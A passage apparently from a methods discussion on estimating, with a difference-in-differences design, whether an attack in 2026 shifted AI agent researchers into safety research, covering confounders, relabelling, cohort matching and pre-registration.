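The estimated additional response of agent researchers is 3 points, the difference between the two groups' changes. The 2-point rise in the other group may reflect both the attack and the general growth of safety research, and this design can't separate the two. With 3,000 agent researchers and 6,000 others in each cohort, the 95% interval around the 3 points would run from about 1.6 to 4.4, but it accounts only for chance differences between individuals. If a funder had announced a large programme on agent security in 2027, that could produce the same 3 points, and a larger panel wouldn't distinguish its effect from the attack's.

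The analyst should therefore look at what kinds of safety work the switchers chose. If they all went into containing and monitoring agents, a new opportunity close to their old work would explain the result just as well as concern about AI. Such an opportunity would be less able to explain moves into more distant subjects, such as how models represent information internally. Experts should also check for relabelling, since after July 2026 an agent researcher has an obvious reason to describe ordinary reliability work as safety research.

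The 2023 cohort has a weakness too, because research on agents was a much smaller field then and may have attracted different people. An analyst could test this by matching the cohorts on career stage and earlier topics, or by using a 2024 cohort with a shorter follow-up.

As of October 2026, hardly any of the papers that would decide the result exist, so an analyst can still publish the groups and rules in advance.
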